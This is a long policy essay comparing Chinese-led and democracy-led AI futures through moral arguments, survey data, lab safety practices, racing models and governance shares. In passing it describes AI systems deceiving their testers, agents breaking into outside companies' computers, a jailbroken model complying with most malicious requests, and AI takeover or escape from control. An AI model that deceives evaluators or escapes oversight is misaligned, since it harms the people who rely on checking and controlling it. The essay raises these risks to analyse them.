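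The size of that loss depends on how much better the best future is than a decent one. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought argue that a civilisation could lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. If value levels off once everybody lives well, the objection is much weaker, because a decent future would already have most of the possible value.

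The argument often comes with a claim that moral progress is mostly Western, which is only partly true. Campaigns against slavery and for women's votes and animal welfare did grow largely in Europe and North America before they spread. But in the fifth century BCE, the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued that people should care about other families and states as they do about their own, and he judged policies by whether they benefited people. These ideas are close to utilitarianism and came more than two thousand years before Jeremy Bentham. The Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the word "conscience" in its first article comes from his attempt to include a Confucian idea. Europeans also ran the Atlantic slave trade and invented fascism and Marxism, the latter still the CCP's official doctrine.

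Authoritarian governments can also adopt a moral reform quickly. The CCP outlawed arranged marriage and concubinage within a year of taking power. But officials chose that reform, and they can stop others. In 2015 the police detained five feminists for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. A 2013 party directive, known as Document No. 9, told officials to resist the promotion of "universal values", civil society and a free press. The claim about the West is therefore weak, though there is strong evidence that the present party restricts moral argument.

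Open argument does not guarantee that a society will correct its moral mistakes either. Americans have been free to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* since it was published in 1975, and they still kill about ten billion land animals a year for food. Groups in a free society might also use AI to isolate themselves and raise their children without exposure to other views. But a pluralist society has a better chance of noticing and correcting moral mistakes, which matters a lot if present morality contains large ones.

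Taiwan is the best evidence that the problem is the regime and not Chinese culture. It was a one-party dictatorship under martial law until 1987, first elected its president directly in 1996, and in 2019 became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. In 2025 Freedom House scored it 94 out of 100, the United States 84 and China 9. (The US government has long been Freedom House's main funder, but no plausible bias explains a gap of 85 points.)

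Taiwan is a single case, and an unusual one. It has 23 million people, depends on American protection and was a Japanese colony for fifty years. Hong Kong is a useful second case because its rules changed with hardly any change in its culture. After Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, opposition parties dissolved and the largest pro-democracy newspaper closed within a year or so.

Taiwan's Kuomintang was organised on Leninist lines and still gave up its monopoly on power, which also offers some hope for the mainland. But its own citizens and Washington pressed it to do so, and a party with AI police and no foreign rival would face neither pressure. And if institutions matter more than culture, American culture won't protect anyone once American institutions are gone.

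### A survey about eternal punishment

A future can also be much worse than empty. Someone with enormously capable AI who wanted people to suffer forever might be able to make it happen. Some defenders of a Chinese-led future think it carries less of this risk, because belief in hell is more common in the West. Pew Research Center's *Views on the afterlife* (2021) reports that most American adults believe in hell, while most Chinese people have no religion that teaches eternal damnation.

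*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes contrary evidence from a survey in six countries. Respondents considered three statements: that people ought to create a hell if none exists, so that the wicked suffer terribly forever; that they would create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever; and that they want the world to have such a system. The analysis counts only people who agreed with a statement, separately chose "forever" as the right length of extreme suffering for the worst people, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it.

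| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

For China alone, the survey's team gives about 16 to 19 percent, and for the United States about 10 to 14 percent.

These numbers are quite uncertain. Of 3,082 people surveyed, only 1,084 remained after the team removed those who failed attention checks, did not report answering with complete honesty, gave an invalid age or seriously contradicted themselves. That leaves an average of about 180 people per country. With samples that small, the gap of five or six percentage points between China and the United States has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so it could easily be due to chance.

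The American and Chinese respondents also came from different recruitment websites. In the samples from China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 51 to 57 percent agreed that we should create hell, but far fewer gave consistent answers to the other questions. Many were probably clicking quickly to earn money or expressing a general dislike of evil people. The team found that its main results held up without the attention checks, which makes random clicking less of a concern but doesn't address differences in translation or in who signs up for such surveys.

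The survey is decent evidence that people can believe in hell without being willing to build one, but it is a poor guide to what a Chinese government would do, because ordinary respondents would not be making its decisions. The essay describes the present CCP as pragmatic and secular, and presents religious fanatics as a greater concern.

### AI takeover on the way

Any comparison of governments assumes that some government stays in control. If a Chinese lead made it much more likely that one would, that could outweigh all the considerations discussed so far.

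The best argument that it would not comes from Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that the party badly wants AI but fears that someone inside or outside the party will use it to take power. He cited a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the member of the party's top committee who oversees technology, about the need to develop the brakes along with the AI. Shih expects the party to put people in agencies and companies whose job is to stop a system if necessary. He is almost certain that DeepSeek already has someone who can shut its system down, because he says every major Chinese internet company does.

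On this view, the party's worst trait, its intolerance of any rival centre of power, becomes useful because it may treat a superintelligent machine as a rival. An American company, by contrast, has investors who want the next model. Chinese courts have also ruled against employers who dismissed workers because AI could do their jobs, and the government has publicised the rulings. This suggests the government will accept slower adoption for the sake of stability, though it is weak evidence of how the government will treat frontier research.

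But Shih's example of a reason to shut AI down is AI that spreads material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors can remove it. Censors can see such material, but a dangerous AI system might do everything its owners asked until they could no longer stop it, and nobody could detect the danger by reading its answers. The party's fear of people could even make matters worse, since a suspicious ruler would want an AI police force that never disobeys.

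Someone also has to report the problem. In Wuhan in early January 2020, the police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, which later killed him. A Chinese engineer who found a model deceiving its testers could tell her superiors, and they might act. But if they did nothing for fear of blame, she would have no newspaper to go to. American companies have tried to keep employees quiet too. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company, a practice it ended within days of it becoming public.

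Chinese laboratories publish less evidence of safety testing. According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research finding that Chinese laboratories acknowledge testing for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted it systematically. The US government's AI testing centre found that a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American models. That test measured only misuse, and a model that refuses malicious requests may still pursue goals its makers never intended.

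Chinese regulation doesn't make up for the missing tests. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, reports that regulators concentrate on politically sensitive content and laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that the rules don't require regular adversarial testing of frontier models. The system depends mostly on researchers behaving ethically and telling the government in time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority. Issue #23 notes that national guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

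There are signs that Chinese testing for frontier risks is improving. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published evaluations of frontier risks that build on the best international practice. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a frontier-risk benchmark from a Beijing safety institute. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added frontier risks to its tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Chinese developers have also had less to test for, because their models have been behind the frontier, where the danger is greatest. Some of the people Asia Society spoke to blamed the limited testing on American chip controls, which leave laboratories with less compute for it.

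American practice is better documented but still hard to call safe. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the leading American companies' safety frameworks as having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking numerical thresholds or properly independent audits. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The agents that broke into outside companies' computers during tests in 2026 were also American. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the American and Chinese governments, the people who know how to test models often have no authority over them.

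The size of the lead may matter more than who holds it. China is behind, so any lead it took would probably be narrow, leaving both countries afraid to slow down. The United States could more easily get far enough ahead to spend some months on safety. Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months partly for this reason. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also recommends decisive American superiority, on the grounds that China's safety culture is the greatest source of catastrophic risk and that diplomacy is unlikely to achieve much.

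In both arguments, the United States is a single competitor, but an American company a year ahead of every Chinese laboratory may have an American rival only a month behind. Pausing would risk its lead over that rival unless the government made both companies pause. A Chinese government could probably impose such a pause on its own companies more easily. On balance, a Chinese lead seems somewhat more likely to end in AI takeover, because it would probably be narrow and because bad news often fails to reach the party's leaders. The difference could disappear if the party came to take losing control of AI as seriously as it takes dissent.

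### Chinese accounts of a good order

Most of these comparisons measure China against liberal standards, but the Chinese government's own account starts from sovereignty. Its 2023 white paper on a "global community of shared future" rejects the idea that a rising power must seek hegemony. Under the Global Civilization Initiative of the same year, countries should not impose their values on others, and the Global Governance Initiative of 2025 begins with the equality of states. A 2023 initiative on AI opposes using the technology to interfere in other countries and calls for keeping it under human control.

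At its strongest, this is a pluralist position. Countries differ in history and wealth, and a poor one may reasonably want roads and hospitals before competing political parties. Many governments in Africa and Asia find this attractive after being lectured by former colonial powers. But the position protects differences among states without protecting people, such as Uyghurs or feminists, who disagree with their own government. China also ignored a 2016 international tribunal ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, though the United States has its own record of ignoring international law when it was inconvenient. And since all these texts describe a world of many states, they are no guide to what Beijing would do if it could dominate the others.

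In *The Tianxia System* (2005), the philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences starts from the world as a whole and revives *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an idea he traces to the Zhou dynasty about three thousand years ago. He argues that international politics fails because every institution represents some part of the world against the rest. A tianxia order would have no outside, and so no foreigners to treat as enemies. Its members would try to reduce hostility before they pursued their own gain. Zhao's standard of "Confucian improvement" requires a change to make everyone better off together, which is stricter than the economists' standard that it make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

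Such an order would have to be voluntary, so Zhao's theory does not justify conquest. Critics doubt it could work that way. Ge Zhaoguang, a historian at Fudan University in Shanghai, objects that the historical tianxia always distinguished insiders from outsiders and Chinese from barbarians, with China on top. William Callahan, a British-based political scientist, argued in 2008 that Zhao's system would replace Western hegemony with a Chinese one. Xu Jilin, a historian in Shanghai, wants to keep the universal ideal but remove its centre and hierarchy.

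The hardest problem is that a political order covering the whole world leaves people who don't want to join with nowhere to go. Liberal universalism has a similar problem, but it at least offers dissenters rights against the majority.

Other Chinese people have argued for liberal universalism itself. Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto first signed by more than 300 intellectuals and activists, called for elections, independent courts and human rights. Liu Xiaobo, who helped write it, received an eleven-year prison sentence and died in custody in 2017.

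### Whether Western authors just prefer their own side

Most people who publish such comparisons live in the United States or an allied country, and some have money at stake. Anthropic, for example, competes with Chinese laboratories. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official under Biden, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that Chinese dominance of AI could spread models unfavourable to "our way of life". That gives people who live differently little reason to oppose Chinese dominance.

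A Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology made the charge more carefully in a reply to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. The student pointed out that the United States encouraged the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 while presenting liberal democracy as a cause for all humanity. On this view, a confident ideology whose followers consider it reasonable can be as dangerous as an openly fanatical one. Any count that attributes deaths to the regime that did the killing will also leave out most of the American role in these deaths.

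One of the essay's writers answered that such crimes break liberal rules, whereas Leninism concentrates power in one party by design, and that free countries eventually open their archives and condemn what they did. Another reader, a liberal, warned that liberals can be too quick to blame communism for communist crimes while treating their own side's crimes as unrelated to liberalism. The writer's answer is still partly right, because courts and a free press do expose crimes that a one-party state can hide. But the correction came decades too late for the Indonesians, and it may never come if AI lets a government entrench itself.

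A fairer test is whether people in a given country can remove their rulers, publish criticism of them and win a case against them in court. The United States does better than China on all three counts. The Chinese signatories of Charter 08 applied the same standard, so the preference for working democracies is more than loyalty to the West.

But the test is about how a government treats its own citizens, and most people are neither American nor Chinese. They can't vote in American elections, and in June 2026 they lost access to two American models overnight. In Gallup's polling, more people around the world disapprove than approve of American leadership, and the same is true of Chinese leadership. Many people outside both countries might be better off in a divided world, where they could turn to one power when the other mistreated them, than if either power won.

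## How much weight the prospect should carry in decisions

A government that fears a Chinese-led future can help its own AI companies move faster. But hurried developers test less, so the policy may also make AI more likely to escape human control. How much of that risk is worth accepting depends on how bad a Chinese-led future would be and how much the policy would reduce the chance of one.

### A formula for the trade-off

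Set the value of a future led by working democracies at 1, and the value of a catastrophe such as an AI takeover at 0. A Chinese-led future has some value *v* on the same scale. At 0.7 it would be much closer to the democratic future than to catastrophe, and below 0 it would be worse than catastrophe. If *x* is the chance of catastrophe, and *q* is the chance of Chinese control when there is no catastrophe, then:

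```
expected value = (1 − x) × (1 − q × (1 − v))
```

Here is an example with invented numbers. If the United States doesn't race, x is 20 percent and q is 25 percent. If it races, q falls to 10 percent but x rises by some unknown amount. Racing is worthwhile as long as x rises by less than this limit:

```
limit = (1 − x) × (fall in q) × (1 − v)
        ÷ (1 − (q after racing) × (1 − v))
```

With v at 0.7, the limit is 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.3 ÷ 0.97, or about 4 percentage points. The last column of the table below gives the limit if Chinese control has only a 30 percent chance of lasting and the future otherwise recovers its full value.

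| Value of a Chinese-led future (v) | Limit if control lasts | Limit if control has a 30% chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 points | 1 point |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 3 points |
| −0.5 | 21 points | 6 points |

The limit depends mostly on how bad Chinese control would be (1 − v) multiplied by the fall in q. Halving either one roughly halves the limit, but people argue much more about the first than the second. With v at 0.2, a policy that cut q from 25 to 24 percent would justify less than one extra point of catastrophe risk. The starting level of x matters less. If it were 50 percent instead of 20, the limit with v at 0.2 would fall from about 10 points to 6.5.

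The last column favors the view that temporary control does little harm. A few decades of repression would be a tiny part of a future lasting millions of years, but they could take up most of the remaining life of someone alive today.

### If the American winner is not democratic

The formula gives every future without Chinese control a value of 1, which is too optimistic. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the case for racing includes a separate claim that American dominance would be good, which its supporters usually take for granted.

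Suppose an American winner had a 50 percent chance of escaping its courts and elections, and that if it did, the result would be worth no more than a Chinese-led future. The limit would fall from about 4 points to 2 with v at 0.7, but only from 10 to 9 with v at 0.2, because a catastrophe would then also destroy less value. If escape were certain, the limit would be zero.

A race could also make an American seizure of power more likely, since it would put very capable AI in the hands of a few officials and company leaders. Suppose it raised the chance that an American winner would escape democratic checks from 10 percent to 30 percent. With v at 0.2, racing would be a mistake even if it didn't raise x, because it would make Chinese control 15 percentage points less likely but undemocratic American control almost 20 points more likely.

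### A simulation of the choice

A Monte Carlo model published in 2024 compares racing with not racing in much the same way, but with ranges in place of single numbers. A computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity at random, repeats this many thousands of times, and averages the results. The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for an international consortium that builds transformative AI without time pressure. These were the average inputs:

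| Who builds it first | Chance of catastrophe | Value without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, while the US stays out | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

To the modeller's surprise, racing had a higher average value than staying out, at 0.754 against 0.722. Campaigning for the consortium was slightly worse than racing if it had a 10 percent chance of success, at 0.748, and better if it had a 20 percent chance, at 0.774. The model tested only those two chances, and interpolating between them puts the break-even point at about 13 percent, rather than the 20 percent usually cited.

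Readers disputed several inputs. In the model, China is certain to get the technology first if the United States stays out, but China might slow down too, or the United States might move more slowly and still win. One reader who had built a similar model found that racing was bad, and had to strain the inputs to reverse the result. The same reader thought a Chinese developer under no pressure would be safer than an American one in a race. That change alone would make staying out the better choice in the 2024 result if it lowered the chance of catastrophe without a race from 15 percent to below about 11 percent.

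The modeller had chosen inputs to suit a typical reader but was personally much more pessimistic, putting the chance of catastrophe at about 60 percent overall, mostly from races, and 45 percent without a race. With those figures, the same calculation values racing at about 0.35 and staying out at about 0.47. So the model is useful for finding which assumptions matter, but it is hardly evidence that racing is right.

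The length of the American lead also matters more than the headline result suggests. The original version of the model drew the two countries' dates separately, so although China was a year behind on average, the United States won just 53 percent of the races. The modeller later linked the dates and reported hardly any change. But with these inputs, an American win is worth 0.855 and a Chinese win 0.64, so anyone confident that the United States would win should find racing more attractive than the model's result implies.

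### When both countries race

An adviser in Beijing could use the same formula with the countries swapped. Suppose each government values the other's victory at 0.2, and each government that races adds 6 percentage points to x. As before, x starts at 20 percent and q at 25 percent. Racing shifts q by 15 points in the racer's favour, and if both race, the shifts cancel out.

| Who races | Value by American standards | Value by Chinese standards |
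|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Only the United States | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Only China | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Some critics of the 2024 simulation thought its biggest flaw was leaving out this prisoner's dilemma. Real governments have a better chance of cooperating than the two prisoners because they can watch each other and respond. One government might hold back if it expected the other to do the same, and to resume racing if the first cheated.

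*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how rivals choose their level of safety. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and a value in between, corresponding to v, if a rival wins safely.

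With two teams that know each other's skill, the leader can afford only so much safety. If it chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* minus the gap in skill. The follower gains from this unless that number is lower than *v × s*, which is what it gets by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of at most:

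```
safety = gap in skill ÷ (1 − v)        (and never more than 1)
```

With a gap of 0.15, the leader's safety is 0.5 if v is 0.7 and about 0.19 if v is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent in the first case and about 81 percent in the second. Rivals take more risk when the gap between them is smaller or when they dread each other's victory. The paper also finds that more teams, and better information about the teams' skills, can make a disaster more likely.

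The v in this formula is the follower's opinion of the leader. If China is behind, American safety depends on how much Chinese leaders fear an American victory. Talk in Washington of using AI to bring down the CCP would therefore pressure American companies to take more risks. The model can't be used to estimate the size of these effects, since nobody knows how many months or chips a skill gap of 0.15 represents. It also assumes that the winner takes everything and that developers know exactly how much risk they are running.

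Rendall and colleagues think a race could cause a war as well as an accident. Governments can count aircraft and missiles but not AI capabilities, so each side might think it would win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its command systems. A country that was falling behind might automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. In the formula, a war large enough to ruin the future belongs in x.

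They also argue that racing might not reduce q, because the United States could lose. This assumes that China isn't yet racing towards superintelligence and that an American race would prompt it to start. People who think China is already competing as hard as its chips allow reject that assumption. Their objection is weaker against the argument about accidents, because American companies can cut corners to beat one another even if China does nothing.

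Racing looks worse still if no country can gain a decisive advantage over another nuclear power. Mateusz distinguishes between the United States ending up stronger than China and ending up better off than it would have been without a race. A race could easily achieve only the first. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted. If a lead in AI gave it only that kind of superiority over China, racing would hardly change who governed the long-run future, but the dangers of the race would remain.

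### Building a lead and spending it

In May 2026, Anthropic argued for a large American lead in AI by describing two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, stopped most distillation and sped up adoption in democracies, and as a result democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, it has left the loopholes open, and Chinese companies have come close to the American frontier or passed it. Anthropic thinks action now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

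The argument is stronger than a simple call to race, because a long American lead might both make Chinese control less likely and reduce the pressure on American companies to release models before testing them properly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports this, as long as the leader's nearest competitor is Chinese and not another American company.

Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months is also very ambitious. If each doubling of the compute ratio adds 3.25 months, as in the earlier rule, a 12-month lead requires the equivalent of about 13 times China's compute, and a 24-month lead about 170 times. The top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, so ending distillation might produce a lead near the bottom of that range. Reaching the top would require a compute ratio about ten times the present one.

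Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies, because they would weaken its Chinese competitors and protect its models from copying. That is a reason to check its claims against other sources. Independent estimates support its account of the chip shortage, but they offer much less support for the assumption that American companies would use a longer lead to work on safety instead of releasing more products.

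Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons: AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July showed what a more capable system might do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

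His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each AI company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would later seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Training would continue under these limits. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

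China is only about half a year behind the United States. If American companies took an extra year to reach some level of capability and Chinese companies continued at their present speed, China would get there first by about six months. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei himself thinks the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. He therefore combines the slowdown with tighter restrictions on China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.

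In practice, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy. A one-year slowdown might therefore shorten the American lead by well under a year. Suppose the slowdown cut x from 20 to 10 percent. If it raised q from 10 to 13 percent, it would be worthwhile even with v at −0.5. If it raised q to 25 percent, it would be worthwhile with v at 0.7, slightly harmful at 0.2 and clearly harmful at −0.5. The case for slowing down is therefore strong if the United States keeps most of its lead, and otherwise depends on v.

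Trump rejected the proposed slowdown because he wants to stay ahead of China, and China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as Cold War thinking. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes other reactions, from suspicion that the essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's sale of shares to complaints that pacing is nowhere near enough. Telling investors that a company's product should improve more slowly seems an odd way to market it, though a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the companies now in the lead.

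In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei objected to treating the odds of disaster as fixed, because they depend on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models. He is right. A common mistake in arguments about racing is to estimate one probability of disaster and use it for every policy. A fair comparison needs a separate estimate for each policy.

### What safety rules cost

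Ordinary safety laws would burden AI developers much less than a slowdown of a year or two. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated the cost of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. He put the cost of the tests at about $25 million and of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training. People at AI companies told him that delay and paperwork would bring the cost closer to 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for future rules, such as outside audits.

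If the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best without these safety rules, it can train one about 9.8 times as large with them. At 3.25 months per doubling, the rules would shorten the American lead by about three days. Alexander compares this with a proposal to sell China advanced Nvidia chips, which he thought would cut the American advantage from at least 10 times to about 2, shortening the lead by more than seven months. He found it strange that some people who oppose safety laws because of China also supported the sales.

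Safety laws might even help the United States stay ahead. Rules that make companies guard their models against escape also make the models harder for spies to steal, and devices that report a chip's location would make chip smuggling harder. Accepting a small burden now could also prevent much harsher laws after an accident.

Alexander's estimate is convincing for the laws he considered. It doesn't apply to Amodei's slowdown, which would shorten the lead by months, and Alexander accepts that much stricter rules could matter if China had solved its chip shortage, perhaps in the 2030s. But the popular argument for repealing these laws because of the danger of Chinese control fails unless three days of lead would noticeably change q.

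*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Its author, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argues that dropping safety rules makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow companies down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, but such percentages mean little, and measured in time, the gap has stayed at roughly half a year since 2023. His argument against the second is better, but his claim that good rules can speed up innovation relies largely on research into environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI.

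Some measures avoid the trade-off. If American companies prevented the theft of their models, both Chinese control and misuse by criminals would become less likely. That is worth doing for anyone who puts v even slightly below 1.

### Competition, caution and loyalty

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky contrasted two ways of thinking about these decisions. The "competition" frame focuses mainly on who is ahead when advanced AI arrives, and the "caution" frame on whether anyone builds it too hastily to keep it under control. The first is mainly about q and v, and the second about x. Karnofsky saw some truth in both but expected people to lean too far towards competition, because he thought beating a villain is more exciting than avoiding an accident and people tend to be too sure who the villains are. The competition frame also favors profitable actions, such as building one's own AI faster.

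American politics since then fits his prediction quite well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies using the story of a race with China to ask for military contracts and lighter regulation. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

This explains why people might overrate the competition frame, but it doesn't show that they do. Someone who puts x at 1 percent could accept a race that doubled it, even with v at 0.7. The caution frame also depends on the premise that catastrophe is fairly likely and that more time would help prevent it. Some AI researchers reject that premise, although the incidents of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss.

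Reasonable people will also disagree about v, because they disagree about what makes a future good. Someone who thinks a future is good enough once everybody lives comfortably might choose 0.9, while someone who thinks the best futures depend on moral discoveries that the CCP would prevent might choose 0.1. Some people would also reject the zero on the scale. A takeover might be worth more than 0 if the AI systems that replaced humanity had good lives, and people who care mainly about preventing suffering might prefer an empty universe to most of the alternatives.

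One way to handle this is to average over the possible values of v. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance to a v of 0.7, 40 percent to 0.2 and 10 percent to −0.5 has an average of 0.38, which allows about 8 points of extra catastrophe risk in the original example. If the worst case were −5 instead, because it involved enormous suffering, the average would fall below zero and the limit would rise to about 14 points, so a 10 percent possibility would account for much of the answer. Anyone who includes such a case for China should also consider how likely it is if the United States wins or after a war.

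Averaging works only if the moral views share a scale. A utilitarian might insist that the loss of trillions of future lives outweighs everything other views care about. Treating every view's best and worst outcomes as equally far apart prevents that, but is somewhat arbitrary. The practical response is to prefer policies that look acceptable over a wide range of v, such as securing models and running cheap safety tests, and to ask for much better evidence before taking large risks that make sense only if v is very low.

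National loyalty probably distorts these estimates too. An American who puts v at 0.2 may be reacting partly to the thought of losing to a rival. If loyalty has doubled their estimate of the gap between the two futures, v should be 0.6, and the limit in the example falls from 10 points to 5. But setting v at 1 to avoid favouring one's own country would also be a mistake, because the signatories of Charter 08 preferred working democracies and had no American loyalty to bias them.

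## What say China should have in rules for AI

If a race would leave both countries worse off, they have a reason to agree on limits. They would then have to decide who sets the limits and who checks compliance, and therefore how much say China gets.

China's "share" can mean three things. One is the share of control it could take by itself, with its own chips, models and factories. Another is the smallest share it would accept in a bargain rather than risk a contest. The third is its fair share, which it could reasonably claim even if it were weak. Kenya, for example, can't take any control over advanced AI and would have to accept whatever the great powers offered, but its 56 million people will live with the results like everyone else.

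### Three ways to measure a fair share

Population is the natural basis for a country's say if everyone who lives under the rules should count equally. It suits safety rules best, since an AI system that escaped control would threaten a farmer in Henan as much as an engineer in San Francisco. Economic output is the natural basis if countries should have a say in proportion to what they pay in, as shareholders do. AI capability is harder to defend as fair. Rules don't work unless the countries that could break them agree, but those countries can be included without being given a larger say. Basing a country's say on capability would also reward the countries that race hardest to build advanced AI.

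| Share of the world total | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17% | 7% | 4% |
| Output at PPP | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Output at market exchange rates | 17% | 22% | 26% |
| Large AI computing clusters, 2025 | 15% | 5% (EU only) | 75% |

China's figure is between 15 and 20 percent in every row, while Europe's ranges from 5 to 22 percent and America's from 4 to 75 percent. The choice of basis therefore matters much less for China than for Europe or America. The compute row is the least reliable, and it omits model quality, where China is much closer to the United States.

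One objection to allocating votes by population is that the unelected CCP, not the 1.4 billion Chinese people, would cast China's votes. This is a good reason not to treat its votes as the voice of the Chinese people, but excluding it would leave them with no representative. A partial answer is to separate benefits from votes. Chinese people could have a claim to a sixth of the benefits of AI, such as cheap medical models, whether or not their government has a claim to a sixth of the votes.

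A country's influence depends on the voting rules as well as its share of votes. With 18 percent of the votes, it can block any decision that requires 85 percent, but it can easily lose every decision that requires a simple majority.

### The IMF as a warning

Voting power in international institutions can lag far behind members' economic weight, as it does at the IMF. Members use a formula as a guide to voting shares, and half of its weight goes to GDP. That GDP measure is weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity. By this measure China has about 18 percent of the world economy, but only about 6 percent of the votes. Japan, whose economy is about a fifth the size of China's in dollars, has slightly more votes than China. EU members together have about a quarter of the votes.

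In 2010 members agreed to raise China's share from just under 4 percent to its present level. The change took effect only in 2016, because the US Congress did not approve it until the end of 2015. In 2023 members agreed to raise every country's quota by half, which leaves the shares unchanged.

China responded partly by starting its own bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in January 2016. China holds about 26 percent of the votes, enough to block major decisions. Britain, Germany and France joined even though Washington had urged allies to stay out. China would probably respond similarly to an AI body that offered it 6 percent of the votes.

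### Why a bargain can beat a contest

Suppose the United States has a 75 percent chance of winning a contest for control of advanced AI, China has a 25 percent chance, and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that each government values control at the square root of its share, so a quarter of the control is worth half as much as all of it. The first part is worth more because a government uses it to protect what it cares about most, such as its own survival.

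```
                  United States      China
75/25 split       √0.75 ≈ 0.87       √0.25 = 0.50
Contest           0.75 × 1 = 0.75    0.25 × 1 = 0.25
```

Both governments prefer the split to the contest, but they would also prefer many other splits. The United States would accept any share above 56 percent (0.75²) and China any share above 6 percent (0.25²), so China could end up with anything from 6 to 44 percent, depending on how well it bargains. A fair share of 15 to 20 percent is within this range, but the bargaining gives the two governments no particular reason to settle on it.

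If value instead rises in proportion to the share of control, the split and the contest are worth the same to each side, 0.75 to the United States and 0.25 to China. The only reason to make a deal is then to avoid the damage a contest would do. If a contest would destroy a tenth of whatever the winner gets, it is worth 0.675 to the United States and 0.225 to China, so a deal acceptable to both has to give China between 22.5 and 32.5 percent. A government that valued half of the control at much less than half the value of full control might prefer to gamble on a contest.

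Which assumption is right depends on what each side wants. A ruling party that wants above all to stay in power at home gets most of what it wants from a small share, but a utilitarian who wants to fill the galaxy with good lives might value the second half of the galaxy as much as the first. Governments are more like the ruling party, so the square-root assumption is probably closer to how they would bargain, though the exact curve is invented.

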